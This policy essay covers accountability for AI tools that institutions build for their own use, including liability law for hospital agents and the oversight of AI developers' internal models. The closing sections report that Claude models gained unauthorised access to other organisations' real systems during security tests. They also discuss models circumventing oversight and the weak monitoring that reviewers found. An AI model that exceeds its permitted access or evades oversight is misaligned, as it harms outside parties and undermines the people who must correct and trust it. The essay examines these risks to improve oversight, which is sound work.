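Whistleblower protection is for cases where someone has reported a problem internally and managers have ignored it. Taylor's warnings about Robodebt and the employees' account of Amazon's outage both came from people close to the work. Outsiders rarely have the access to discover such faults, so protecting insiders may be the only way to learn of failures that an in-house tool's owner wants to hide.

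Legal protection for employees who disclose wrongdoing may not be enough. Australia already had such a law for public servants when Robodebt began, and the legal advice still stayed secret for years. An employee has to know that the law applies, trust it and be willing to risk a career on it. Lavingia has said that DOGE ended his role soon after he spoke to a journalist about the work.

The law may also protect only reports of certain kinds of wrongdoing. EU law protects people who report breaches of many EU rules, including those on product safety. A hospital employee who reported that an in-house device did not meet the safety requirements would probably be protected, because those requirements still apply under the exemption. An employee who reported dangerous errors by a tool that was not a medical device might not be, because the hospital might have broken no rule the law covers. Protecting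 any good-faith report of serious danger to patients would solve this, but managers would then face more mistaken complaints.

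## Who pays when someone is harmed

If a patient does learn that the hospital's discharge agent caused an injury, the patient can claim compensation. Some people think this threat makes most other rules unnecessary, because a hospital that must pay for every injury its agent causes will test the agent properly without a regulator telling it to.

### The argument that liability is enough

The argument draws on the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's 1970 proposal that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party can be hard to identify when a hospital buys an agent. The vendor wrote the software, the hospital chose the settings and trained the doctors, and after an overdose each can blame the other. A hospital that built the agent did all of this itself. It cannot blame a vendor for a dose that its own instructions produced, and it can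 correct those instructions the same day.

Liability also works well for tools that are hard to classify, because nobody has to decide in advance whether an agent is a medical device, or whether switching to a new language model is a big enough change to require another review. Courts deal only with tools that have hurt someone, so a hospital with a dozen harmless agents would not pay for a dozen reviews. The hospital also knows its own wards and notes better than an inspector does.

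Insurers can add to the pressure. In the mid-1980s Harvard's teaching hospitals adopted common standards for monitoring patients under anaesthesia, partly because anaesthesia claims were costing their insurer so much. Serious accidents became rarer, although better monitoring equipment was arriving at the same time. An insurer that covered many hospitals could charge a hospital more for using an agent that nobody had tested on complete runs.

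### When the threat is too weak

The economist Steven Shavell showed in a 1984 paper that liability gives too little incentive to prevent harm if injured people often fail to sue, or if the responsible party cannot pay in full. Suppose thorough testing would cost the hospital $300,000 and prevent ten injuries, each causing $200,000 of harm. The testing is worthwhile because it prevents $2 million of harm. If the hospital had to pay for all ten injuries, it would save money by testing. If it had to pay for only one, it would spend $300,000 to save $200,000. Testing saves the hospital money only if it would otherwise pay for more than 15 percent of the harm.

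The true share may be far lower. Localio and colleagues (1991) matched malpractice claims to hospital records from New York in 1984 and found that fewer than 2 percent of patients injured by negligence had filed a claim. That figure is old, and people with severe injuries are more likely to sue. But patients harmed by an agent may be even less likely to sue than other patients, because they cannot bring a claim about the agent's role if they never learn of it.

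Direct evidence that liability improves care is also weak. Mello and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 studies, mostly American, and found that most showed no link between a greater risk of being sued and better care. The studies compared places and periods with more or less liability, so they do not show what would happen if hospitals faced none, but they are a reason not to rely on lawsuits alone.

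Some makers cannot pay claims. Theranos had little left for its customers when it collapsed, and Walgreens, which had hosted Theranos testing centres in its shops, agreed in 2023 to pay $44 million to settle their claims. Most hospitals carry insurance or set money aside for claims, but cover for AI is becoming less certain. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Malpractice policies are separate, but a hospital should check that its malpractice policy covers a tool it built.

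### The kidney ruined by a hospital's own fluid

Liability is possible only if the law applies to a maker that sold nothing. The European Court of Justice dealt with this problem in *Henning Veedfald v Århus Amtskommune* (2001).

In November 1990 Henning Veedfald was about to receive a kidney from his brother at Skejby hospital in Denmark. After surgeons removed the kidney, staff flushed it with a fluid to prepare it for transplant. The fluid was defective, an artery became blocked, and the kidney was unusable. Another hospital's dispensary had made the fluid, and the same county, Århus, owned both hospitals.

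Veedfald sued the county under Denmark's product liability law, which implemented a 1985 European directive. Under that directive, a producer was liable for a defective product even if it had been careful. It could avoid liability by proving that it had not put the product into circulation, or that it had made the product for no economic purpose and outside its business. The county relied on both exceptions, arguing that the fluid was strictly for internal use and had never left the control of its own staff, and that taxpayers funded both hospitals.

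The European Court of Justice rejected both arguments. It reasoned that the fluid did not need to leave the hospital's sphere of control, because a patient has to enter that sphere to be treated. The judges saw no reason why a patient's rights should depend on whether the hospital made the fluid or bought it. The court also held that public funding did not make the work charitable. The county had admitted that a private hospital would be liable in the same situation.

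Agence Europe's *Hospitals must compensate patients victims of the use of defective products* (2001) reported that some experts called the ruling revolutionary. The ruling covered a defective product that the hospital had made and then used in treatment, which is close to the discharge agent's situation. But it did not make hospitals liable without fault for their services in general, and national law still governed a surgeon's mistake.

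A hospital can be better protected from liability if it buys a product than if it makes one. In 2011 the same court considered a case in which a heated mattress had burned a 13-year-old boy during surgery at a French hospital. The directive did not make the hospital liable, because it had only used the mattress, but the court allowed France to hold it liable without fault under national law.

### What the new directive adds

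Veedfald's case concerned a liquid, and lawyers long disagreed about whether the 1985 directive covered software. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces the 1985 directive, settles the question by including software, and specifically AI systems, in its definition of a product.

The directive also explicitly covers in-house tools. Its definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who "develops, manufactures or produces a product for their own use". Liability can begin when a product is put into service, meaning its first use in the course of a commercial activity if it has not already been placed on the market. The activity does not have to make money. The preamble gives products made for a publicly funded service as an example, so a public hospital would have little chance of succeeding with the county's argument.

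A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several rules make this easier:

- If the patient shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the hospital to disclose relevant evidence. If the hospital refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
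- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of such a defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

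The hospital can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, but it is not enough that the hospital itself didn't know. Once Duke had published its dosing fault, for example, another hospital would struggle to argue that such a fault was undiscoverable.

A hospital could still argue that its agent merely gave bad information, but this argument should usually fail, because the new directive treats an AI system as a product and the fault lies in how the system produced the dose. The argument has a better chance if the agent accurately quoted a guideline that was wrong. The directive excludes information, and in 2021 the European Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish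 on their skin for hours instead of minutes.

The disclosure rules are weaker for in-house medical tools. A court can presume that a product is defective if the law requires it to record its own operation and it cannot do so. But the AI Act's record-keeping duty probably doesn't apply to an exempt in-house device, so the hospital may have no logs, even though it must hand over any it has.

### Harm that the directive does not cover

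The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, the kinds of harm that many in-house tools at banks and public agencies cause. A nurse unfairly rejected by a hospital's AI recruitment agent would have to use discrimination law, and a small business wrongly refused a loan by a bank's AI agent may have no claim at all.

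In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims like the nurse's. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, and described renewed calls for legislation. Eight days later, Stanciuc (2026) reported that lawmakers were split over reviving such rules, in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

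### How many countries have enacted it

Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by December 9, 2026, and many will be late. Less than four months before the deadline, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Germany has since finished. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed the law on October 8 and published it on October 27, while Austria still had only a ministry's draft in early December.

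The German government's bill, Bundestag *Drucksache 21/4297*, had no separate clause on products made for the maker's own use. This probably makes little difference, because the bill defined a manufacturer as anyone who develops or makes a product, and it covered products that their maker is the first to use. German courts must also interpret the law in line with the directive as far as they can.

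In a country that misses the deadline for enacting the directive, a patient's rights may depend on whether the hospital is public or private. Under EU law, people can often rely on a sufficiently clear directive against a public body even if the state has not enacted it, but not against a private body. The European Court of Justice applied this rule to a British health authority in 1986. A patient of a private hospital would have to rely on existing national law, perhaps helped by the Veedfald ruling, or sue the state for its delay.

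The directive covers products put into service after December 8, 2026. Its original text said "after 9 December 2026", but Reed Smith explains that a correction changed the date. An agent that a hospital already uses generally stays under the old law. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a later modification or update may bring an older product under the new law. The change has to be substantial, such as altering the agent's purpose and adding a risk the hospital had not assessed. Correcting a spelling mistake in the agent's instructions would not count, but letting it place orders without a doctor's signature almost certainly would.

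National laws will also differ in ways that affect a patient's claim. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, found that nine countries, including Germany and Denmark, had chosen to keep the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Finland's draft did not include it. Compensation for pain and suffering also depends on national law.

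Great Britain still uses a product liability law based on the 1985 directive, so the status of software there remains uncertain. Northern Ireland has to implement the new directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. A patient injured by the same agent could therefore have a stronger claim in Belfast than in Manchester.

### Suing a hospital in the United States

American patients usually have to prove negligence, which means showing that a doctor or hospital failed to take reasonable care and that this failure injured them. For a doctor, the standard is what a competent doctor in the same field would have done, and the patient normally needs an expert witness to explain it.

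A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of its employees. Many American doctors are not hospital employees, but courts often hold the hospital liable anyway if the patient reasonably believed they were. Since an Illinois case in 1965, courts in many states have also let patients sue a hospital for its own failings, such as poor equipment or inadequate supervision. A hospital that put an untested AI agent on its wards could be negligent in this way.

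American product liability is stricter. A company that sells a product with a manufacturing defect is liable even if it was careful, and many states apply the same rule to dangerous designs. But courts have mostly refused to apply this rule to hospitals, because they regard hospitals as service providers. In 1954 New York's highest court decided that a hospital had not sold a patient the blood it gave her, even though it had charged her for it. In 1986 a California appeals court ruled that Cedars-Sinai hospital was not strictly liable for a defective pacemaker, because its business was treating patients, not selling pacemakers.

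These rulings make sense for products that a hospital buys, because the patient can still sue the manufacturer, and the manufacturer designed the product and can make it safer. Neither reason applies to an agent that the hospital designed itself. An American court could follow the reasoning in Veedfald's case and treat the hospital as a manufacturer, but it would have to depart from decades of decisions that depend on whether the hospital sold something. More likely, a patient injured by an in-house agent would have to prove negligence, while a patient injured by a vendor's agent might also have a product claim.

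That second claim is uncertain, because American courts have not settled when software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the design of Character.AI, a chatbot app, to proceed after the suicide of a 14-year-old user. The companies being sued later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

### The misread gene test

American courts can treat laboratories as providers of medical care too. In 2007 Athena Diagnostics, which later became part of Quest Diagnostics, tested a gene from Christian Millare, a boy with seizures, and reported a variant of unknown significance. He died after a seizure in January 2008, aged two.

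His mother, Amy Williams, alleged that published research had already linked the variant to Dravet syndrome, a severe form of epilepsy. Some common seizure drugs can make Dravet syndrome worse, and she said her son's doctors had kept giving him such drugs because of the report. The laboratory reclassified the variant as disease-causing in a revised report in 2015, and she sued the next year.

In *Williams v. Quest Diagnostics* (2018), South Carolina's Supreme Court held that a genetic laboratory counts as a licensed health care provider when it tests for a disease at a doctor's request. The court was answering a question from a federal court and did not decide whether the laboratory had made a mistake. The ruling mattered because South Carolina generally bars malpractice claims more than six years after the event, and Williams had sued eight years after her son's death.

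The law's protection for medical providers therefore worked against someone who, on her account, could not have known of the error until the laboratory revised its report. Patients in such a state may also be too late to sue if a hospital discovers, in the eighth year of using its own agent, that an early version misread doses. Under the new EU directive, patients have three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable, normally up to a limit of ten years after the product enters service.

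### California's rule on autonomous AI

In California, a hospital sued over harm allegedly caused by its AI agent cannot defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own. AB 316, a 2025 law that took effect in January 2026, bars this defence for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI system. The law covers a hospital that builds its own agent, because the hospital develops, modifies and uses it.

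The law doesn't make hospitals strictly liable. A hospital can still argue that the agent did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault. Even without the law, courts might well have rejected the defence that the agent acted autonomously. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own misleading answer about bereavement fares, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

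### The same overdose under both systems

Take the earlier example of the tenfold dose of blood thinner, which a doctor signed and which left the patient bleeding internally.

| | EU country that has enacted the directive | Typical American state |
|---|---|---|
| Main defendant | The hospital, as manufacturer | The doctor who signed, and the hospital |
| What the patient must prove | A defect, an injury and a link, with help from presumptions | Lack of reasonable care, an injury and a link |
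| Would careful testing protect the hospital? | No, unless nobody could have discovered the defect | It may, if the doctor was careful too |
| Could the patient also sue the model's supplier? | Yes, if the model was itself defective | Possibly, if the court treats the model as a product |

In the EU, the patient would probably win. A tenfold dose looks like an obvious malfunction, and bleeding is a typical result of too much blood thinner, so the court could presume that the tool was defective and that the defect caused the bleeding. The hospital could not reduce what it owes by blaming the doctor, because a third party's mistake does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the patient. The directive's preamble also treats lapses of concentration as foreseeable, and a tired doctor missing an error among 40 proposals is a good example.

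The American patient would probably win too, but for a different reason. A competent doctor should notice a tenfold dose, so the patient's lawyer could argue that the doctor was wrong to sign off on it, and might never need to examine the agent. The hospital or its insurer would pay for the doctor's mistake. This weakens the claim that liability makes hospitals improve their tools, since the hospital could respond by retraining the doctor instead of fixing the agent.

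Harm from a smaller error is much harder to prove. Suppose 2 percent of patients on the correct dose have serious bleeding, and a slightly excessive dose raises this to 3 percent. If 1,000 patients receive the excessive dose, about 30 will bleed, including about 10 who would not have bled on the correct dose. But each of the 30 can show only a one-in-three chance that the agent's error caused the bleeding. American courts generally require a patient to show that the error more likely than not caused the injury, so all 30 could lose, and the hospital could pay nothing for an error that injured about 10 people. The EU's easier standard might help if judges accept a one-in-three chance as "likely".

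The American patient would also need evidence that the hospital had been careless in building or testing the agent. The hospital would have to produce many of its records, but state laws often protect its internal safety reviews. These laws, like the federal protection for reports to patient safety organisations, can keep the best evidence from a patient. In the EU, proof that the hospital had broken the conditions of its exemption could serve as evidence of fault in a separate claim under national law.

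### What the model's supplier owes

The hospital may want the supplier of the language model to share the cost, but standard contracts give it little help. In the business terms it published in November 2023, OpenAI did not promise accurate output and told customers to check it. It generally limited its total liability to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. It agreed to defend customers against certain copyright and patent claims, but not against claims by injured patients. Customers had to cover OpenAI's losses from claims about applications they had built with its models.

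Under such terms, a hospital that had paid $400,000 for the model in the past year and owed a patient $2 million could recover at most $400,000. It would first have to prove that the supplier broke the contract, which is hard when the supplier never promised a correct dose. A large hospital group might negotiate better terms, and the law firm Sheppard Mullin's advice to seek indemnities applies here too. But a supplier has good reason to refuse, since an indemnity could make it pay for harm caused by instructions it did not write.

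This contract does not bind EU patients. The maker of a defective component can be liable together with the maker of the finished product, and the patient can claim the full amount from either. If a language model is a defective component of the discharge agent, the patient could sue the model's supplier, whatever the supplier agreed with the hospital.

The supplier has a strong defence, because it is liable only if a defect in the model made the agent defective, not if the hospital's design was to blame. A general model that sometimes makes arithmetic errors may be as safe as the public expects, even though an agent that relies on it to calculate doses is not. The supplier would be more likely to be liable if it had marketed the model for dosing, or if one of its updates made a previously reliable agent misread ordinary notes.

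After paying the patient, the hospital could try to recover money from the supplier, but the outcome would depend on their contract and national law. The European Union lets small software companies agree with a customer that the customer will not seek repayment from them. If the hospital used free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, the developers would not be liable under the directive, and the hospital would have nobody to share the cost with.

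### Why so few claims reach judgment

There is very little case law on medical AI, and even less on tools that hospitals built. Mello and Guha (2024), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, searched more than 800 American court cases about AI and other software and found 51 decisions in which software errors had allegedly caused physical injury. Most of those 51 decisions concerned conventional software rather than AI.

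Malpractice claims rarely reach a verdict. Jena and colleagues (2012) studied about 10,000 closed claims against American doctors. Some 55 percent led to a lawsuit, and 4.5 percent of those lawsuits reached a verdict, or about 250 in all. Doctors won four-fifths of them, so patients won at trial in only about 50 of the original 10,000 claims. Many other patients received settlements, which are often confidential. A settlement can compensate the patient fairly, but other hospitals do not learn from it what went wrong or what testing a court would consider adequate.

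Duke University developed a test for choosing chemotherapy that relied on falsified data. Patients and their families sued over the clinical trials that used it. Duke settled in 2015 on undisclosed terms, shortly before a court trial was due to start, so no court decided what a university owes patients when it relies on its own faulty test.

Pursuing a claim is also slow and expensive. Studdert and colleagues (2006) found that American malpractice claims took an average of five years from injury to resolution, and that lawyers, experts and courts cost 54 cents for every dollar paid in compensation. A hospital might replace its agent's language model ten times in that period. Few lawyers will take a case worth $50,000 if they have to reconstruct what an old version of the agent did.

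The best-known American lawsuit about a healthcare company's own prediction tool concerns insurance, not treatment. Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in 2023 over nH Predict, a tool from one of its subsidiaries that estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. They alleged that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed denials, and that more than 90 percent of the appealed denials were overturned. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 90 percent figure is not the tool's error rate. UnitedHealth denied that it used the tool to decide coverage. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims but let those based on the insurance contract continue.

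The EU's directive should make case law somewhat easier to find, because countries must publish final judgments from their higher courts and the Commission must keep a public database of them. Settlements and most first-instance decisions will still be missing.

### When the hospital belongs to the state

Public bodies build many of their own tools, and special rules often limit what they pay. In the EU, national law cannot cap or exclude a public hospital's liability under the new directive. American governments have much more protection.

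Patients at the federal government's hospitals for veterans can sue the government for negligence, but not under strict product liability. A judge hears the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages. The government is also immune from suits over decisions that involve policy judgements. It might argue that choosing to build an agent instead of buying one was such a decision, though this would not excuse a doctor who carelessly signed a dangerous order.

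State rules vary. Texas generally limits claims against a state hospital to $250,000 per person. Except in vehicle accidents, the patient usually has to show that the injury came from the condition or use of property, and personal property must be tangible. In 1994 the Texas Supreme Court ruled that information in medical records is not tangible. A patient could argue that the drug caused the bleeding, but the hospital would reply that the fault lay in the agent's information. If the hospital won, it would owe the patient nothing, though the same error could cost a private hospital millions.

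In England, NHS hospitals pay into a shared scheme that covers clinical negligence claims, so an injured patient gets paid even if the hospital couldn't afford the claim alone. The scheme also spreads the cost across other hospitals, so the one that built a bad agent bears only part of it. Charging hospitals with more claims a higher contribution can restore some of their incentive to prevent harm. Denmark and Sweden go further and compensate many injured patients without requiring them to prove that anyone was at fault.

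Large group claims can still make a state pay. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system that wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. The state argued that the people accused could not sue it for damages, but the Michigan Supreme Court allowed their case to proceed in 2022, and the state agreed to pay $20 million. Australia settled a class action over Robodebt in 2020 for A$112 million, in addition to refunds and cancelled debts. In 2025, after the Royal Commission revealed what officials had known, it agreed to pay another A$475 million. Taxpayers funded both Australian settlements, and the second came about a decade after the first legal warnings.

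## AI developers that run their own models

Patients, benefit claimants and borrowers sometimes notice that an institution's tool has treated them wrongly, and a few of them complain or sue. But when an AI company uses an unreleased model to write its code and run its experiments, almost nobody outside the company can notice a fault. The company trains and tests the model, decides whether the results are good enough, and is the only user. The model may also be more capable than any model on sale.

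### How internal deployment differs from public release

Internal deployment begins when a model starts doing real work inside the company that made it. Companies can use such models in any department, including legal and human resources, but researchers worry most about their use in AI research, where a model helps design and train its successor. Kwon and Casper report in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that AI wrote about 90 percent of the company's code.

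Some internal models reach the public later. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) put the best internal models about two months ahead of the best public ones on average.

| | Public release | Internal deployment |
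|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | The model refuses harmful requests, and filters and usage limits add protection | Often fewer limits, and some versions comply with any request |
| Access | Customers get limited permissions through a fixed interface that logs their use | Staff may change the model's instructions and tools, and the model may read company code or start training runs |
| Visibility | Users, researchers, journalists and competitors can spot problems | Outsiders see only what the company discloses |

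These differences are partly reasonable. Employees are not anonymous, and some research requires a model that does not refuse. But Kwon and Casper point out that an employee with the right permissions could use a powerful system to cause harm, either deliberately or through badly written instructions. They also argue that the public has a stake in internal models even if every released model is safe, because companies use internal models to build the next public ones.

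### Whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use

The AI Act does not expressly include or exclude internal deployment. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2026) examines the arguments on both sides and favours a reading under which the Act covers most such deployment, but accepts that the question is still open.

The main argument that the Act covers internal use relies on the words "for own use", which also make a hospital the provider of its own recruitment tool. The Act's definition of an AI system does not distinguish between systems for customers and systems for staff. If an American company gave its employees in Paris an internal coding agent, it would arguably be putting that agent into service. The Act also covers foreign providers when people in the EU use a system's output, so sending the agent's research results to the Paris office might be enough for the Act to apply.

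This argument works for AI systems, which combine a model with the tools and interfaces that let it act. But the most relevant duties here are those for general-purpose models, because an AI company's own research is generally not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. For models, the Act mentions only placing on the market, so a company could argue that a model it never sells is exempt. The Act's preamble, however, treats a model as placed on the market if the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Pistillo finds this persuasive, since a model can do little research until the company connects it to code, data and computing power.

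The preamble also makes an exception for models that a company uses only in internal processes, if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect anyone's rights. An AI company might argue that its research fits this exception, but a regulator could reply that designing the next model is essential for a company that sells models.

A separate exemption covers systems and models that a company makes specifically for scientific research and development and uses for that "sole purpose". Pistillo reads this narrowly. The word "sole" seems to exclude a general model that also drafts contracts, and the preamble treats product-oriented research differently from scientific research. The Act defines neither kind of research, so Pistillo draws on the EU's chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction. That law defines scientific research as work done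 under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production.

A company is probably doing scientific research when it trains a small model with a deliberate flaw to study whether safety training removes it, but probably not when it uses its best model to make its training runs more efficient. Scale is an unreliable guide to what counts as research, because the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and purely scientific. Purpose is not much clearer, because a model might discover a new machine learning method that the company publishes as science and then uses in its next product. The broad meaning of scientific research in EU data protection law, which includes privately funded work and technological development, would also favour the companies.

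The Act also excludes research, testing and development done before a system enters service. This could cover training a model, but not its later use by staff. The two can overlap, as when Anthropic gave its staff several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional use while the model was in the late stages of training.

The argument that the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models used internally rests largely on its preamble, which can help courts interpret the Act but cannot override its articles. If the Act does cover them, companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models must evaluate their internal models for the ability to automate AI research, which the code lists as a source of systemic risk.

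### Three gaps in oversight

Kwon and Casper compared the EU's rules with American laws and bills from 2025 and found three gaps that could leave internal systems without oversight.

Some laws have unclear scope when developers use their own models internally. The EU's rules are an example, and even laws that mention internal use can be vague. California's and New York's laws require a company to review its risk assessments when it decides to use a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". A company could keep calling a model experimental while its staff came to depend on it.

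Another gap is that assessments happen at fixed points, while internal systems keep changing. A company might assess a research agent in January, then train it further on company code and give it new tools throughout February. By March the agent may be able to do much more, but the company may have judged each change too small to report. Hospitals have a similar problem when a supplier replaces the model behind their agent, but the supplier can at least announce the change, whereas an AI company would have to report its own.

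Regulators also lack information. They cannot ask for records of a system they do not know exists, and an unreleased system produces no customer complaints or outside research that might reveal it. Kwon and Casper's clearest example is a Senate bill introduced in September 2025. It would let the federal government request a developer's code, training data and models, but its ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only when a system left the developer's custody. A company could break the law for years by running a system internally, and the government might find out only from a whistleblower.

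### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address internal use of AI models more explicitly than EU law does. Both place their main duties on large frontier developers, which train the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each company must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

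| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |
| Must developers register? | No | Yes, with renewal every two years |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Confidential, usually quarterly | Confidential, quarterly |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
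| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes, for staff who work on these risks | No |

Kwon and Casper wrote in January 2026, before New York opened its register. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November that a first violation of the New York law can bring a fine of up to $1 million. Officials will learn from the register which companies the law covers, but not which internal models those companies run.

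A large AI developer, unlike a hospital that quietly repairs its own agent, must report critical incidents under both laws, even if only staff used the model involved. Less serious incidents don't qualify, so many near misses will stay private. The regular summaries do not have to include the underlying test results, and neither law sets up an independent check of the summaries' accuracy. Public transparency reports are still required only when a developer releases a model.

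An Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could check what a company says about itself, which no official in California or New York has to do. But if auditors confirm only that a company followed its own framework, the audits will not show whether the framework was good enough.

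### Anthropic's reports on its own risks

Anthropic has published more about its internal models than the law requires, and it let METR review parts of its reports. This makes Anthropic the best-documented case of an AI company assessing itself. But Anthropic chose to cooperate, so other companies' self-assessments may be worse.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. In its May review, METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found that the evidence in the report did not support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few respondents and poorly framed questions, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence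 alone.

Anthropic's next report, the 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026), covers some unreleased models, describes a review before internal deployment, and includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. According to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of misalignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a gap in its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse that it had missed for eleven months.

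Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had disclosed alarming information it could have kept private, including that unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring. These disclosures are evidence that voluntary reporting can work, though only Anthropic knows what it left out.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view of the August rating. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version suggested that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the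 public evidence implied. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted this review but did neither.

If a model is found safe mainly because it is not capable enough to do great harm, that finding does not apply to the more capable models that AI companies are always trying to train.

### The threshold of doubled progress

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote the threshold, updated it between its two risk reports, and decides when it has been met. Banks that estimated their own risk had similar discretion.

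Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Anthropic was less certain in a private version that METR read. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that it thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from data in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it hid how close the company's estimate was to its own twofold threshold.

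METR spent eleven weeks investigating. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, examined internal data and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

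That conclusion is very uncertain. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores put progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and estimates from other reasonable methods ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Benchmarks alone therefore could not show whether progress had doubled. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up, but called this substantially uncertain too. Staff estimates were unreliable, much as Stanford's physicians had overestimated the time their discharge tool saved. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

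METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thought those models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

In a stock market filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, thought the company had already crossed it. On November 10, Anthropic amended its filing to say it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

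Fixed deadlines also become less useful when a company's progress speeds up. If progress doubles in speed, a quarterly summary covers what used to be six months' worth, and an annual audit covers what used to be two years' worth.

### How much METR could see and tell

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But readers cannot check how METR weighed the hidden evidence, and METR acknowledged that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it did not independently validate them the way another hospital could validate a discharge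 agent.

Anthropic found an incident that its own review had missed while preparing material for an outside evaluator. In July, it searched about 141,000 records of security tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search missed some relevant records, which staff discovered in August while gathering material for the evaluator, METR. Those records contained a fourth incident, from January.

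Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four known incidents is weak evidence that the search is accurate, because a method that misses 30 percent of incidents would still find all four about 24 percent of the time, and because Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search. People could not have read 9.2 million records, but an outside evaluator could test the search by planting invented incidents among them and counting how many it finds.

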